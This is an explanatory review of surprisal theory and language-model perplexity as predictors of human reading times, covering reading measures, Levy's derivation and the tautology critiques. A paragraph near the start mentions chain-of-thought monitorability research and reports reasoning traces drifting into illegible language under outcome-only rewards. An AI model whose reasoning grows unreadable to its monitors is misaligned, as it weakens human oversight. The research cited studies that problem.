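# Surprisal theory and language-model perplexity as a predictor of human reading ease

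## Surprisal, perplexity and how reading effort is measured

Surprisal theory, proposed by John Hale in 2001 and developed by Roger Levy in 2008, is an account of why some words take longer to read than others. It holds that a word takes more effort to read the more unexpected it is, given the words before it. Psycholinguists have since tested the theory by recording reading times. They now usually measure how unexpected each word is with a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word. A text's perplexity is the average unexpectedness of its words, converted to another scale. Engineers mostly use perplexity to compare language models. Some researchers also treat it as a rough sign of how natural a text is, which can lead to treating it as a sign of how easy the text is to read.

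That step is tempting for reasoning traces, the text that many language models write before they answer. People read traces to check what a model is doing, which works only if the traces stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe traces that drift into odd and sometimes illegible language when training rewards only a correct final answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades each trace from 0 to 4 and counts it as legible if a human with the user's language skills can follow it, even where the reasoning is confused. An automatic measure that takes little compute would save much of that grading. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses signs such as length, repetition and backtracking. Another candidate is perplexity under a reference model, a fixed model that scores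 text it may not have written.

### From one word to a whole text

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A word that the context makes certain has a surprisal of zero.

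The perplexity of a text of $N$ words is two raised to the average surprisal:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(w_i)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)^{-\frac{1}{N}}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, in order. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, the mean is 2.25 bits, and the perplexity is $2^{2.25}$, or about 4.8. Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, interpret perplexity as a weighted average of the number of options the model chooses between. In the example, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nearly five equally likely words. Many papers use natural logarithms and raise $e$ to the average instead, which gives the same perplexity. Because perplexity is based on an average, length alone does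 not raise it, and very different texts can have the same value. For example, a text with three certain words and one word of nine bits also has a perplexity of about 4.8.

Strictly, the probability in surprisal theory is the reader's. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the comprehender's predictive distribution, which nobody can observe and which studies approximate with a language model. For model surprisal to predict reading times, readers must slow down at words they did not expect, and the model's probabilities must be close enough to theirs.

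Models also divide text differently from readers, into tokens that may be shorter than a word. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many reading studies still use, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". Researchers usually add the surprisals of the pieces, as Oh and Schuler (2022) do in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. This gives the word's surprisal, because the probabilities multiply and their logarithms therefore add. Perplexity still depends on how the text is split, because it divides by the number of tokens. Suppose the model in the example split the last word into two tokens of 1 and 2 bits. The total would still be 9 bits, but the mean over five tokens would drop to 1.8 bits and the perplexity to about 3.5.

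### The perplexity of a model and the perplexity of a text

A perplexity score depends on both the model and the text, so researchers compare models on the same text. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word. Hao and colleagues ran a range of models over the Dundee Corpus, a set of British newspaper editorials with eye-tracking data. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 87.6, against 205.7 for a 5-gram model trained on a small news corpus. A 5-gram model predicts each word from only the previous four, by counting sequences. The 5-gram model in the study scored 141.2 on test text from its own corpus.

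Perplexities can be compared only between models with the same vocabulary, because a model with more words to choose from gives each word less probability on average. XLNet, which has a different vocabulary and an unusual training procedure, had the worst perplexity in the comparison, 489.2, but its surprisals predicted the Dundee reading times better than those of every other model except GPT-2.

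Researchers score texts by keeping the model fixed and changing the text, and the uses described here involve no human readers. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model an original and an altered version of the same abstract and counts the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity for spotting garbled messages when there is no original for comparison, but considers it only a weak proxy for fluency and not a measure of meaning. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removes steps from reasoning traces and treats a step as unimportant if perplexity stays the same without it. The paper traces perplexity back to a 1977 paper by Jelinek and colleagues.

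The perplexity of a text depends on the choice of reference model. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) reports the perplexity of one set of reasoning traces under four Llama models of different sizes. The values range from 1.4 to 2.0, which the paper describes as a narrow range. The difference is proportionally larger in bits, because a perplexity of 1.4 corresponds to an average surprisal of about half a bit and a perplexity of 2.0 to one bit.

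Much of the research on perplexity and reading compares language models with different perplexities. Several studies up to 2020 found that models with lower perplexity produce surprisals that predict reading times better, while Oh and Schuler found the reverse among the larger models that followed. Each comparison keeps the texts, readers and reading times the same and changes only the model. The results may help in choosing a reference model, but they cannot show that people read low-perplexity texts more easily than high-perplexity ones. Testing that requires one model, many texts, and readers whose effort differs from text to text.

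### How researchers record reading effort

In self-paced reading, a sentence appears one word at a time. Each button press reveals the next word and hides the last, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. The method is quick, so *The HeCz corpus*, a large collection of reading data on Czech newspaper headlines, uses it instead of eye tracking. It is also unnatural because readers cannot skip a word or look back, and *Predictability effects during reading comprehension* suggests that this makes the task more demanding than ordinary reading.

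During eye tracking, readers can move their eyes freely. The eyes jump along the line and rest between jumps, and each rest is called a fixation. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles and found that the average fixation lasts about 190 milliseconds. Researchers calculate several measures of reading time from fixations. Suppose a reader fixates a word for 200 ms, fixates it again for 100 ms, jumps back to an earlier word for 250 ms, returns to the original word for 150 ms and then moves on. Ignoring the time the jumps take, the measures are as follows.

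| Measure | What it covers | In the example | Mean in Berzak and colleagues, ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 200 ms | 194 ms |
| First-pass duration, also gaze duration | From entering the word from the left until leaving it in either direction | 300 ms | 218 ms |
| Go-past duration | From entering the word from the left until leaving it to the right, with any time spent on earlier words | 700 ms | – |
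| Total duration | All fixations on the word | 450 ms | 307 ms |

Go-past duration can exceed total duration, as it does here, because it includes time spent going back over earlier words. A backward jump is called a regression, and in ordinary reading Berzak and colleagues counted 23% of the jumps from fixated words as regressions. Readers skipped 55% of words on the first pass and never fixated 36% of them at all. Analyses of duration usually leave out skipped words, and since readers skip predictable words more often, the averages exclude many of the easiest words.

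Researchers commonly take the early measures, such as first fixation, as signs of word recognition and associate the late ones with slower, more deliberate processing. *Cuentos*, a corpus of Spanish stories, follows the same division. The effort a word causes can spill over onto the next word or two, so many analyses also include the properties of the preceding words.

### Cloze probability

Before language models were good enough to estimate how predictable a word is, researchers measured it by asking people. In the cloze task, which Taylor introduced in 1953, participants see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The cloze probability of a word is the share of participants who produce it. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) takes an example from an earlier experiment by Brothers and Kuperberg. Across the experiment's sentences, about 91% of participants guessed the target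 word when the context pointed strongly to it, as when a sentence about terrible vision leads up to "glasses". About 20% guessed it from a vaguer context, and about 1% from an uninformative one.

Collecting cloze data takes many people. For the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short English passages, 478 people supplied only about 40 answers per word. With so few answers, many words in the text have a count of zero, which would make their surprisal infinite, so researchers smooth the counts. Nair and Oh add one to the count of each word and 200 to the number of answers. Any word that none of 40 people produced then gets a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits, whether it is mildly unusual or absurd.

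A language model gives every word its own probability with little computation, and its surprisals also tend to predict reading times better than cloze surprisals do. On all four eye-tracking measures that Nair and Oh examined, adding GPT-2 surprisal improved a regression that already contained cloze surprisal, but adding cloze surprisal to one that already contained GPT-2's did not. When they drew only as many sample words per context from GPT-2 as there were human answers, its advantage disappeared. Part of that advantage therefore came from the model's finer-grained probabilities, and cloze data with many more answers might predict reading times just as well. Nair and Oh also warn that a model has seen far more text than any reader, so it may predict reading times well for reasons that have little to do with human expectation. Cloze data remain useful for checking this. Hao and colleagues,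 for instance, judge models by how closely their surprisals correlate with surprisals from human guesses.

### How researchers measure fit

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words longer than common ones, whatever the context. Researchers therefore begin with a baseline regression that predicts the time on each word from its length, its frequency and its position in the sentence or text. For eye tracking they usually add whether the reader fixated the previous word. Most of these regressions also allow for some people reading faster than others. Researchers then add surprisal as a predictor, fit the regression again and measure how much the prediction improved.

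Researchers usually measure how well surprisal predicts reading times by the gain in log-likelihood. A fitted regression assigns a probability density to each reading time, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these densities. The gain is the log-likelihood with surprisal minus the log-likelihood without it, and each unit of gain makes the observed times about 2.7 times as probable. For gaze durations on the Dundee Corpus, Hao and colleagues report a gain of 332.7 from GPT-2 surprisal and 32.3 from 5-gram surprisal. Both figures come from the same readers, words and baseline, so GPT-2 surprisal predicts how long people looked at each word better than 5-gram surprisal does.

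The gain in fit is harder to interpret outside such a matched comparison. It grows with the number of observations, so Nair and Oh average it over them. The averaged gains are so small that they plot some of them in ten-thousandths, which reflects how noisy a single reading time is. Adding any predictor also improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so they calculate the gain on a held-out tenth of the data and repeat this ten times.

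The estimated effect of surprisal also depends on the baseline. Rare words tend to be unexpected, so if the baseline omits frequency, some of frequency's effect can be attributed to surprisal. Nair and Oh include a frequency term. Oh and Schuler omit it from their main analysis, but they let each word have its own average reading time, which partly makes up for the omission. On the Dundee data, however, they found that regressions with clearly different likelihoods made prediction errors of nearly the same size, and the two measures agreed only after they removed the separate averages.

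The gain also doesn't show how large the effect is in milliseconds, which requires the slope of the regression. In Berzak and colleagues' data, each extra bit of surprisal is associated with 6.7 ms more total duration on a word, and each extra letter with 12.7 ms more, in a regression that also includes word frequency.

The gain also does not depend on the average level of surprisal. If a model doubled every surprisal, the regression would halve the slope, and its predictions and the gain would stay the same. The perplexity would change, however. In the four-word example, the surprisals would become 2, 4, 6 and 6 bits, and the perplexity would rise from about 4.8 to about 22.6. Perplexity depends only on the average surprisal, so it does not capture the word-to-word variation that determines the fit to reading times.

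## Why an unexpected word should take longer to read

People interpret a sentence as they hear or read it. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy 2007, published in *Cognition* in 2008) cites an experiment in which listeners looked at a picture and turned their eyes to the objects that suited a verb as soon as they heard it. Many theories of the time explained difficulty by readers' limited memory, since some sentence structures need more of it than others. Hale and Levy looked instead at what readers expect and how much of that expectation a new word overturns.

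### Hale's parser

In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) took his probabilities from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. The parser used a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules for building phrases, each with a probability. For example, one rule might build a verb phrase from a verb alone, and another from a verb and its object. The probability of a whole analysis is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it.

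Each new word fits some analyses of the sentence and rules out others. Hale defined the load on the reader by the total probability of the analyses that the words have ruled out, expressed as the surprisal of the current word. The intuition is that giving up a likely analysis takes more work than giving up an unlikely one. Hale also held that people use the rules of the grammar directly when they process a sentence, but by 2026 many surprisal studies had replaced the grammar with a neural network.

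### From changed beliefs to surprisal

Levy kept the probabilities but did not tie them to one grammar. He starts from the complete structures a sentence could turn out to have. A structure contains the whole string of words and whatever else the reader works out about it, such as its grammar. "The girl saw the boy with a telescope" has two structures, because either the girl or the boy may have the telescope. At every point the reader assigns probabilities to the structures that fit the words so far, then updates them at the next word. Suppose a reader has reached "The girl saw the boy" and considers only four ways the sentence could continue.

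| Structure | Probability before "with" | Probability after "with" |
|---|---|---|
| ... yesterday | 1/2 | 0 |
| ... in the park | 1/4 | 0 |
| ... with a telescope (the girl uses it) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| ... with a telescope (the boy has it) | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The word "with" rules out two structures that together had three quarters of the probability. The probabilities of the other two each quadruple, which keeps their ratio the same and makes them add up to 1.

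Levy makes one assumption about effort, which is that the difficulty of a word depends on how far it moves the reader's beliefs. He measures that movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. If $P_k(T)$ is the probability of structure $T$ after $k$ words, the divergence caused by the next word is

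$$D(P_{k+1} \,\|\, P_k) = \sum_{T} P_{k+1}(T) \log \frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)}$$

where the sum covers the structures that still fit after word $k+1$. The definition of conditional probability gives $P_k(T)$ as the joint probability of $T$ and the first $k$ words, divided by the probability of those words. Because $T$ already contains the words, the joint probability is simply $P(T)$, the probability of the structure before the sentence began:

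$$P_k(T) = \frac{P(T)}{P(w_1 \dots w_k)}$$

The same holds after word $k+1$. When one expression is divided by the other, $P(T)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = \frac{P(w_1 \dots w_k)}{P(w_1 \dots w_{k+1})} = \frac{1}{P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)}$$

Every surviving structure therefore grows by the same factor. Its logarithm is a constant, so it comes out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities $P_{k+1}(T)$ add up to 1. That leaves

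$$D(P_{k+1} \,\|\, P_k) = -\log P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)$$

which is the surprisal of the word. In the example, both surviving structures grow from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the divergence is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The probability of "with" was 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and its surprisal is also 2 bits.

In Levy's account, readers do not need to predict words separately, because their beliefs about the sentence already imply a probability for every possible next word. This answers the objection to expectation theories that constantly predicting the next word would waste a reader's effort.

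Levy's theory also makes the unexpected prediction that ambiguity can make a word easier to read. In the example, "with" has a surprisal of 2 bits because it fits two structures, each with a probability of 1/8. If the grammar did not allow the boy to have the telescope, and that structure's 1/8 went to "in the park" instead, "with" would have a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits. A theory in which rival analyses compete would instead predict that the tie between the two structures slows the reader down.

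Levy calls surprisal a causal bottleneck because, in his theory, sentence structure affects reading difficulty only through word probabilities. Two very different grammars therefore make the same predictions about reading if they give every word the same probability. Levy uses this to reinterpret a study in which the probability of a word given only the previous word predicted reading times on British newspaper articles. McDonald and Shillcock, who ran the study, took this as a sign that readers track pairs of words. Levy replies that any model in which neighbouring words affect each other would produce the correlation, and he cites later work in which the effect disappeared once the experimenters tightly controlled cloze probability. The bottleneck made it easy for researchers to replace Hale's parser with whatever model estimated probabilities best. It is also now at the centre of the dispute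 over whether surprisal explains anything.

### Why the relation should be logarithmic

Levy's derivation yields a logarithm because the Kullback-Leibler divergence contains one, so readers who doubt that this divergence measures effort have no reason to accept the result. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, give a different argument, which Hoover summarises in the doctoral thesis *The Cost of Information* (2024). The argument assumes that processing time is some function of probability, and that the same function applies whether text is divided into phrases, words or parts of words. Smith and Levy prove that the function must then be linear in the logarithm of probability.

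If the first word of a two-word phrase has probability 1/2, and the second has probability 1/4 given the first, the phrase has probability 1/8. If reading time depends on probability, and the time for the phrase is the sum of the times for its words, the function relating the two must turn multiplication into addition. Among smoothly varying functions, only multiples of the logarithm do that. In bits, the words have surprisals of 1 and 2, and the phrase has a surprisal of 3. If reading time were instead one minus the probability, the words would take 0.5 and 0.75 units, or 1.25 in total, while the phrase would take 0.875. The argument assumes that reading times add up at every scale, so it fails if readers save time by recognising a familiar phrase as a single unit.

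Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) compare the logarithmic account with one in which reading time falls linearly as probability rises. A linear relation would fit a mechanism in which context prepares the reader for likely words in advance, saving time in proportion to each word's probability. The two accounts differ most for rare continuations. Halving a probability from 1/2 to 1/4 and halving it from 1/200 to 1/400 both add one bit of surprisal, so the logarithmic account predicts the same slowdown for each. On the linear account, the second slowdown is a hundred times smaller. Brothers and Kuperberg's results favoured the linear account, but most large studies of natural reading favour the logarithm or a still steeper curve.

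### What happens in the reader's head

Neither derivation describes the steps a reader takes from one set of beliefs to the next. Hoover points out that no known processing algorithm takes time in direct proportion to surprisal. A reader might, for example, guess at interpretations, choosing likely ones more often, until one fits the new word. A word with probability 1/4 would need four guesses on average, and a word with probability 1/32 would need 32. The average number of guesses rises eightfold while surprisal rises only from 2 bits to 5. This is a simple form of sampling, and Hoover argues that sampling algorithms as a family predict reading times that rise faster than surprisal.

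Norris (2006) proposed a more concrete mechanism, in which a reader gathers visual evidence until it is strong enough to identify the word. Likely words need less evidence, and the average time increases linearly with surprisal. Smith and Levy (2008), in *Optimal Processing Times in Reading*, object that such models require control over how long to keep looking, which listeners don't have over speech. Hoover adds that the model covers recognising a word but not fitting its meaning into the sentence.

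Hoover also questions the step in Levy's proof that replaces the joint probability of the structure and the words with $P(T)$. This replacement works only if each structure determines the exact words. If readers care about meaning, and the same meaning could be worded in several ways, surprisal is larger than the change in belief. Hoover gives two examples in which a reader assigns probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 to two meanings, and the next word rules out the likelier one. The change in belief is 2 bits in both. In the first example, the remaining meaning always produces the observed word, so the word has probability 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. In the second, it produces the word only one time in eight, so the probability is 1/32 and the surprisal is 5 bits, although the reader has learned nothing more about the meaning.

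Typing errors show most clearly that a word can be improbable without changing the reader's beliefs much. A misspelt word is very improbable as a string of letters, so standard surprisal theory predicts that it takes much more effort to process, yet a reader who immediately recognises the intended word has almost nothing to revise. Hoover therefore proposes that the change in the reader's beliefs determines processing effort, and that surprisal is an upper limit on this change. The proposal explains more but is harder to test, because a language model provides a word's probability but doesn't directly measure the reader's beliefs about meaning.

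### Cotterell's charge of tautology

Researchers put a language model's probabilities in place of the reader's, and Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that if they may choose any model they like, the theory can never turn out to be wrong. He writes the theory as

$$d(w \mid c) = -a \log q(w \mid c) + b(c)$$

where $d(w \mid c)$ is the difficulty of word $w$ in context $c$, $q$ is a language model, $a$ is a positive constant, and $b(c)$ is a baseline that can differ between contexts. Given any set of difficulties, he can build a model that satisfies the equation:

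$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Suppose only three words can follow a context, and their difficulties $d$ are 1, 2 and 3 on some scale. The values of $e^{-d}$ add up to 0.553, and dividing each value by 0.553 turns them into probabilities.

| Difficulty | $e^{-d}$ | Probability | Surprisal (natural logarithm) | Difficulty minus surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
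| 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.59 |

The surprisals differ from the difficulties only by a constant of 0.59, which becomes part of the baseline. The same recipe would also fit absurd data. If readers of "She had terrible vision, so she bought new" took longest over "glasses" and least time over "trousers", it would give "trousers" a probability of 0.67 and "glasses" 0.09, and surprisal would again match the reading times perfectly.

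The construction works only if the probabilities define a language model over finite texts, and they might not if ending a sentence became ever more difficult as the sentence grew. Cotterell thinks real readers easily meet this condition, since the known extra difficulty at the end of a sentence does not seem to grow with the sentence's length.

Cotterell concedes that his argument has a gap if the theory drops the baseline, because the constant differs between contexts. In practice this gap does little to protect the theory, because no experiment measures the difficulty of every possible next word, and the unmeasured words can take up any spare probability. In the example, difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 could be the surprisals of words with probabilities 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.45 spread over other words. Requiring all readers to share one model is a more useful restriction.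 If difficulty varied from person to person, the construction would produce a different model for each reader, and he acknowledges that his argument does not use this constraint.

None of this shows that surprisal theory is false. Cotterell agrees that researchers don't accept just any model, but he complains that they have stopped giving reasons for the ones they use. Hale could defend his grammar as something people have in their heads. Later papers moved to recurrent networks and then to transformers, the design behind GPT-2, usually without arguing that these resemble a reader.

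Cotterell compares the situation to an old criticism of natural selection. If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" is true by definition. Philosophers of biology answered by tying fitness to an organism's body and behaviour in its environment, which a biologist can study before counting the offspring. He wants the language model to be similarly based on facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory, that researchers establish without using reading times.

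### The reader's probabilities and the corpus's probabilities

Cotterell distinguishes the reader's internal model, $p_H$, from the distribution of texts that people write, $p_C$, from which a training corpus is a sample. Studies of reading often treat the two as one. Saying that a language model approximates $p_H$ does not by itself remove the tautology, because if reading times are the only evidence about $p_H$, researchers can always suppose a $p_H$ that matches them.

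For two decades, he argues, the field avoided the problem by assuming, usually without saying so, that the right language model is $p_C$. He calls this the corpus assumption. It makes the theory falsifiable, because anyone can estimate $p_C$ from text without using reading times. It may also be justified. If people produce and understand language with the same internal model, the texts they write reflect their expectations when they read, and $p_C$ is a noisy copy of $p_H$.

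The corpus assumption has a further consequence that Cotterell calls the scaling implication. Training a language model to give its corpus a high probability moves the model closer to $p_C$, so its surprisals approach those of $p_C$. A model's perplexity on new text from the same source is lowest when the model equals $p_C$. So if the surprisals of $p_C$ determine difficulty, the models with the lowest perplexity should fit reading times best. Results up to 2020 mostly agreed with this, but later and larger models fit worse. Cotterell concludes that the corpus assumption has failed and that the theory has therefore lost its foundation.

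Cotterell proves less than the slogan that bigger models should fit better. He shows that with more and more training data, the fit converges to that of the best model of the chosen type, but not that it rises steadily on the way. A peak and then a fall in fit would contradict the corpus assumption only if the models were approaching $p_C$ itself, and the largest models might instead be approaching only the nearest distribution that their design can represent. Cotterell considers it plausible that modern models come close to $p_C$, but says this is an assumption. He also leaves open whether the choice of corpus is at fault. A model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and one trained on Reddit approach different distributions, and a model of conversational speech might obey the scaling implication even if models of web text do not.

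Researchers did not apply the corpus assumption strictly even when it seemed to work. They compared many models and reported the ones that fit reading times best, and later studies adopted those models, so reading data slightly influenced each choice of model. Some researchers have gone further and trained language models directly on reading times, including times from garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis. Cotterell sees this as his construction carried out in practice.

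Cotterell answers two defences of the theory. One appeals to rational analysis, an approach in psychology that assumes people are well adapted to their surroundings. On this view, a reader who predicts as well as possible would have expectations close to $p_C$, and any departure from $p_C$ reflects limited memory or attention. Cotterell accepts this if the limits are specified using independent evidence. If they are left vague, they can be used to explain away any result, and the theory becomes a tautology again.

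The other defence comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists always test a theory together with additional assumptions. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, is also empty if "force" means whatever makes the equation true. It gains content from separate laws, such as gravitation, that specify the forces in advance. Astronomers who trusted those laws predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Mercury's orbit also showed irregularities, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Cotterell thinks that changing the language model whenever the predictions fail resembles the search for Vulcan.

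The comparison is fair to studies that choose a model after seeing the data, but less fair to studies that fix one beforehand. Applying an unmodified GPT-2 to new reading times is a real test, because its surprisals might not improve on predictions from word length and frequency. Still, a success would not explain why GPT-2 should resemble a reader, and a failure would not show whether GPT-2 or surprisal theory is at fault.

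Cotterell names two partial remedies. Lossy-context surprisal, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy proposed in 2020, calculates probabilities from an imperfect memory of the preceding words. Research on memory can independently justify how the model forgets, but a later version still took its word probabilities from GPT-2. The other remedy, the BabyLM project, trains models on the kind and amount of language that a child might encounter. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the design of the network, which also needs justifying. It is also not obvious that adults read according to the statistics of what they heard as children.

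### Whether surprisal is a theory

A second paper from July 2026 criticizes the same practice on different grounds. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) write "Surprisal" for the theory and "surprisal" for the number that researchers calculate. They object to treating the numbers from different language models as interchangeable. The practice draws support from Levy's bottleneck, because if difficulty depends only on a word's probability, how a model arrives at that probability should not matter. They call this belief representation-agnosticism and reply that many different processes can produce similar numbers. A good fit to reading times therefore reveals little about the process in a reader.

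To show how different the processes can be, they compared three models of similar size. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it, while RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. For 3,085 sentences with human guesses for the missing word, they applied each model's final prediction step to its intermediate layers, which shows roughly what the model would predict partway through the computation. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but their earlier layers differed. In Pythia the probabilities of the words people had guessed rose gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply at the last layer.

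In a second experiment, on the passages of the Provo Corpus, they counted how many of each model's top ten predictions at each layer were real words. Pythia predicted strings of symbols in its early layers and more words in later ones. RoBERTa predicted words in its first and last layers but fragments and punctuation in between. GPT-2 mostly predicted common words at every layer, apart from a dip just before the final one.

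These experiments show that the models compute differently, which supporters of the theory could readily accept. Levy claims that the intermediate steps don't affect reading difficulty as long as the word probabilities agree, and those of GPT-2 and Pythia nearly do. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' argument is stronger as a complaint about explanation. They doubt that a number would be worth having without a claim about how people arrive at it, even if the models agreed exactly.

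They also cite an error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used set of self-paced reading times. Its maintainers announced in May 2025 that the original release had shifted the times by one word, so researchers had been matching each word with its neighbour's reading time. Published studies had found that surprisal predicted these misaligned times. Some of that success could come from effort spilling over from one word to the next. Even so, if surprisal can predict times assigned to the wrong words, its success is weak evidence for a claim about effort on particular words.

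Defenders of surprisal theory often appeal to David Marr's three levels of explanation for systems that process information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level its representations and procedures, and the implementational level its physical machinery. They treat surprisal theory as a computational account of what makes words difficult, and the choice between a grammar and a neural network as an algorithmic detail.

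Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that a computational account should reveal properties of the system that hold whatever algorithm it uses. A researcher who picks the best-fitting network has already picked an algorithm, and that algorithm is too opaque to reveal such properties. The group asks researchers to state in advance which models of readers they consider plausible, and to stop choosing between models by fit alone.

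Cotterell accepts that surprisal theory belongs at the computational level but denies that this solves its problem. Someone still has to specify which probabilities the language model approximates, and the tautology he describes arises at that step. He also thinks the objection from Buxó-Lugo and colleagues would apply to every measurement of a computational theory, since all of them use some algorithm. They anticipate this and limit the objection to black-box models, but Cotterell finds no definition in their paper that would count a transformer as a black box but not a probabilistic grammar. In his view, a network that nobody can fully interpret could still be used, provided that its limits come from independent evidence about readers.

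## Evidence that word surprisal predicts reading time

Few researchers doubt that surprisal and reading time are linked, though Cotterell and Buxó-Lugo et al. question what the link would explain. The link appears in both self-paced reading and eye tracking, whether the probabilities come from simple word counts or large neural networks. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the relation, how much of it is due to word frequency, and how much it depends on the reader's goal.

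### How many milliseconds a bit costs

Smith and Levy (2013) tested their argument that reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability. They used self-paced reading times from 35 people reading short passages of American English, and eye-tracking data from 10 readers in the Dundee Corpus. They estimated word probabilities with an n-gram model and fit a regression that allowed a curve of any shape. Reading time rose almost linearly with surprisal, by about 3.75 ms per bit.

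That slope is small. A nine-bit increase in surprisal, from a word with a probability of 1/2 to one with a probability of 1/1024, adds about 34 ms to reading time, or roughly 15% of the average first-pass duration in Berzak and colleagues' data.

Most of the evidence had come from English, so *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used MECO, a collection of eye-tracking data from people reading the same 12 simplified Wikipedia-style articles in their own languages. Each language had data from 29 to 54 native speakers. The researchers analysed seven Indo-European languages plus Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. They calculated surprisal with mGPT, a multilingual model, and with models they trained on each language's Wikipedia.

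With mGPT, surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration and total duration in every language. For gaze duration, log-likelihood rose by 0.012 to 0.040 per word, which makes each observed time about 1% to 4% more probable under the regression. Reading time increased by 2 to 4 ms per bit of surprisal, with the smallest effect in Hebrew and larger ones in Dutch, Russian, Greek and Italian. The previous word's surprisal added up to 2 ms per bit, whereas Smith and Levy had found the previous word's effect about as strong as the current word's.

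The agreement with Smith and Levy's 3.75 ms is weaker than it looks. Wilcox and colleagues point out that n-gram models generally give higher surprisals than neural networks, so a bit is not quite equivalent in the two studies. They also counted a skipped word as zero milliseconds and averaged the times over readers, so their slope reflects both longer looks at unexpected words and less frequent skipping of them.

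The researchers could not explain why surprisal predicts reading better in some languages than in others. Surprisal improved predictions more in Russian and Italian than in Spanish and Hebrew, although Spanish and Italian are closely related. Differences in the amount of training text do not account for this, because a similar pattern appeared when every language's model was trained on 30 million tokens.

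In Berzak and colleagues' English regression, one extra letter added about as much to a word's total duration as two extra bits of surprisal. A ten-letter word took an estimated 76 ms longer than a four-letter word of equal frequency and surprisal, and a ten-bit word took an estimated 60 ms longer than a one-bit word of equal length and frequency. The surprisal slope, 6.7 ms per bit, is higher than in MECO partly because total duration includes rereading.

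Frequency is harder to compare, because studies usually measure it on a different scale from surprisal. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) includes both predictors in an analysis of Spanish reading. Surprisal had the more precisely estimated effect, about 13 standard errors from zero, against four to five for frequency, depending on the source of the frequency counts. These figures measure how consistently each predictor was associated with reading time, not which one slows readers more.

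### The shape of the curve

Surprisal theory predicts that reading time increases linearly with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Researchers have also proposed curves that bend upwards or downwards. The choice of curve matters most for texts in which a few words are very surprising, as the two four-word texts of equal perplexity from the first section show. The table gives the total predicted reading time for each text in arbitrary units, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

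| Assumed cost of a word | Text with 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits | Text with 0, 0, 0 and 9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (straight line) | 9 | 9 |
| Surprisal to the power 4/3 (bends upwards) | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Surprisal to the power 3/4 (bends slightly downwards) | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| One minus the probability (levels off) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, the two texts take equally long to read. If the curve bends upwards, one very surprising word adds more reading time than the same number of bits spread over several words, and if it bends downwards, it adds less. The last row shows the linear relation between reading time and word probability that Brothers and Kuperberg found, under which a nine-bit word takes little longer to read than a three-bit one.

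Hoover and colleagues (2023) predicted the upward curve from sampling algorithms. Another line of research starts from the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that speakers and writers spread information evenly over a sentence. An upward curve would give them a reason to do so, because spikes in surprisal would be disproportionately hard for their audience to process. Meister and colleagues (2021) reported evidence for such a curve, but the strongest evidence came from people's judgements of how acceptable sentences were, and their reading data were less clear.

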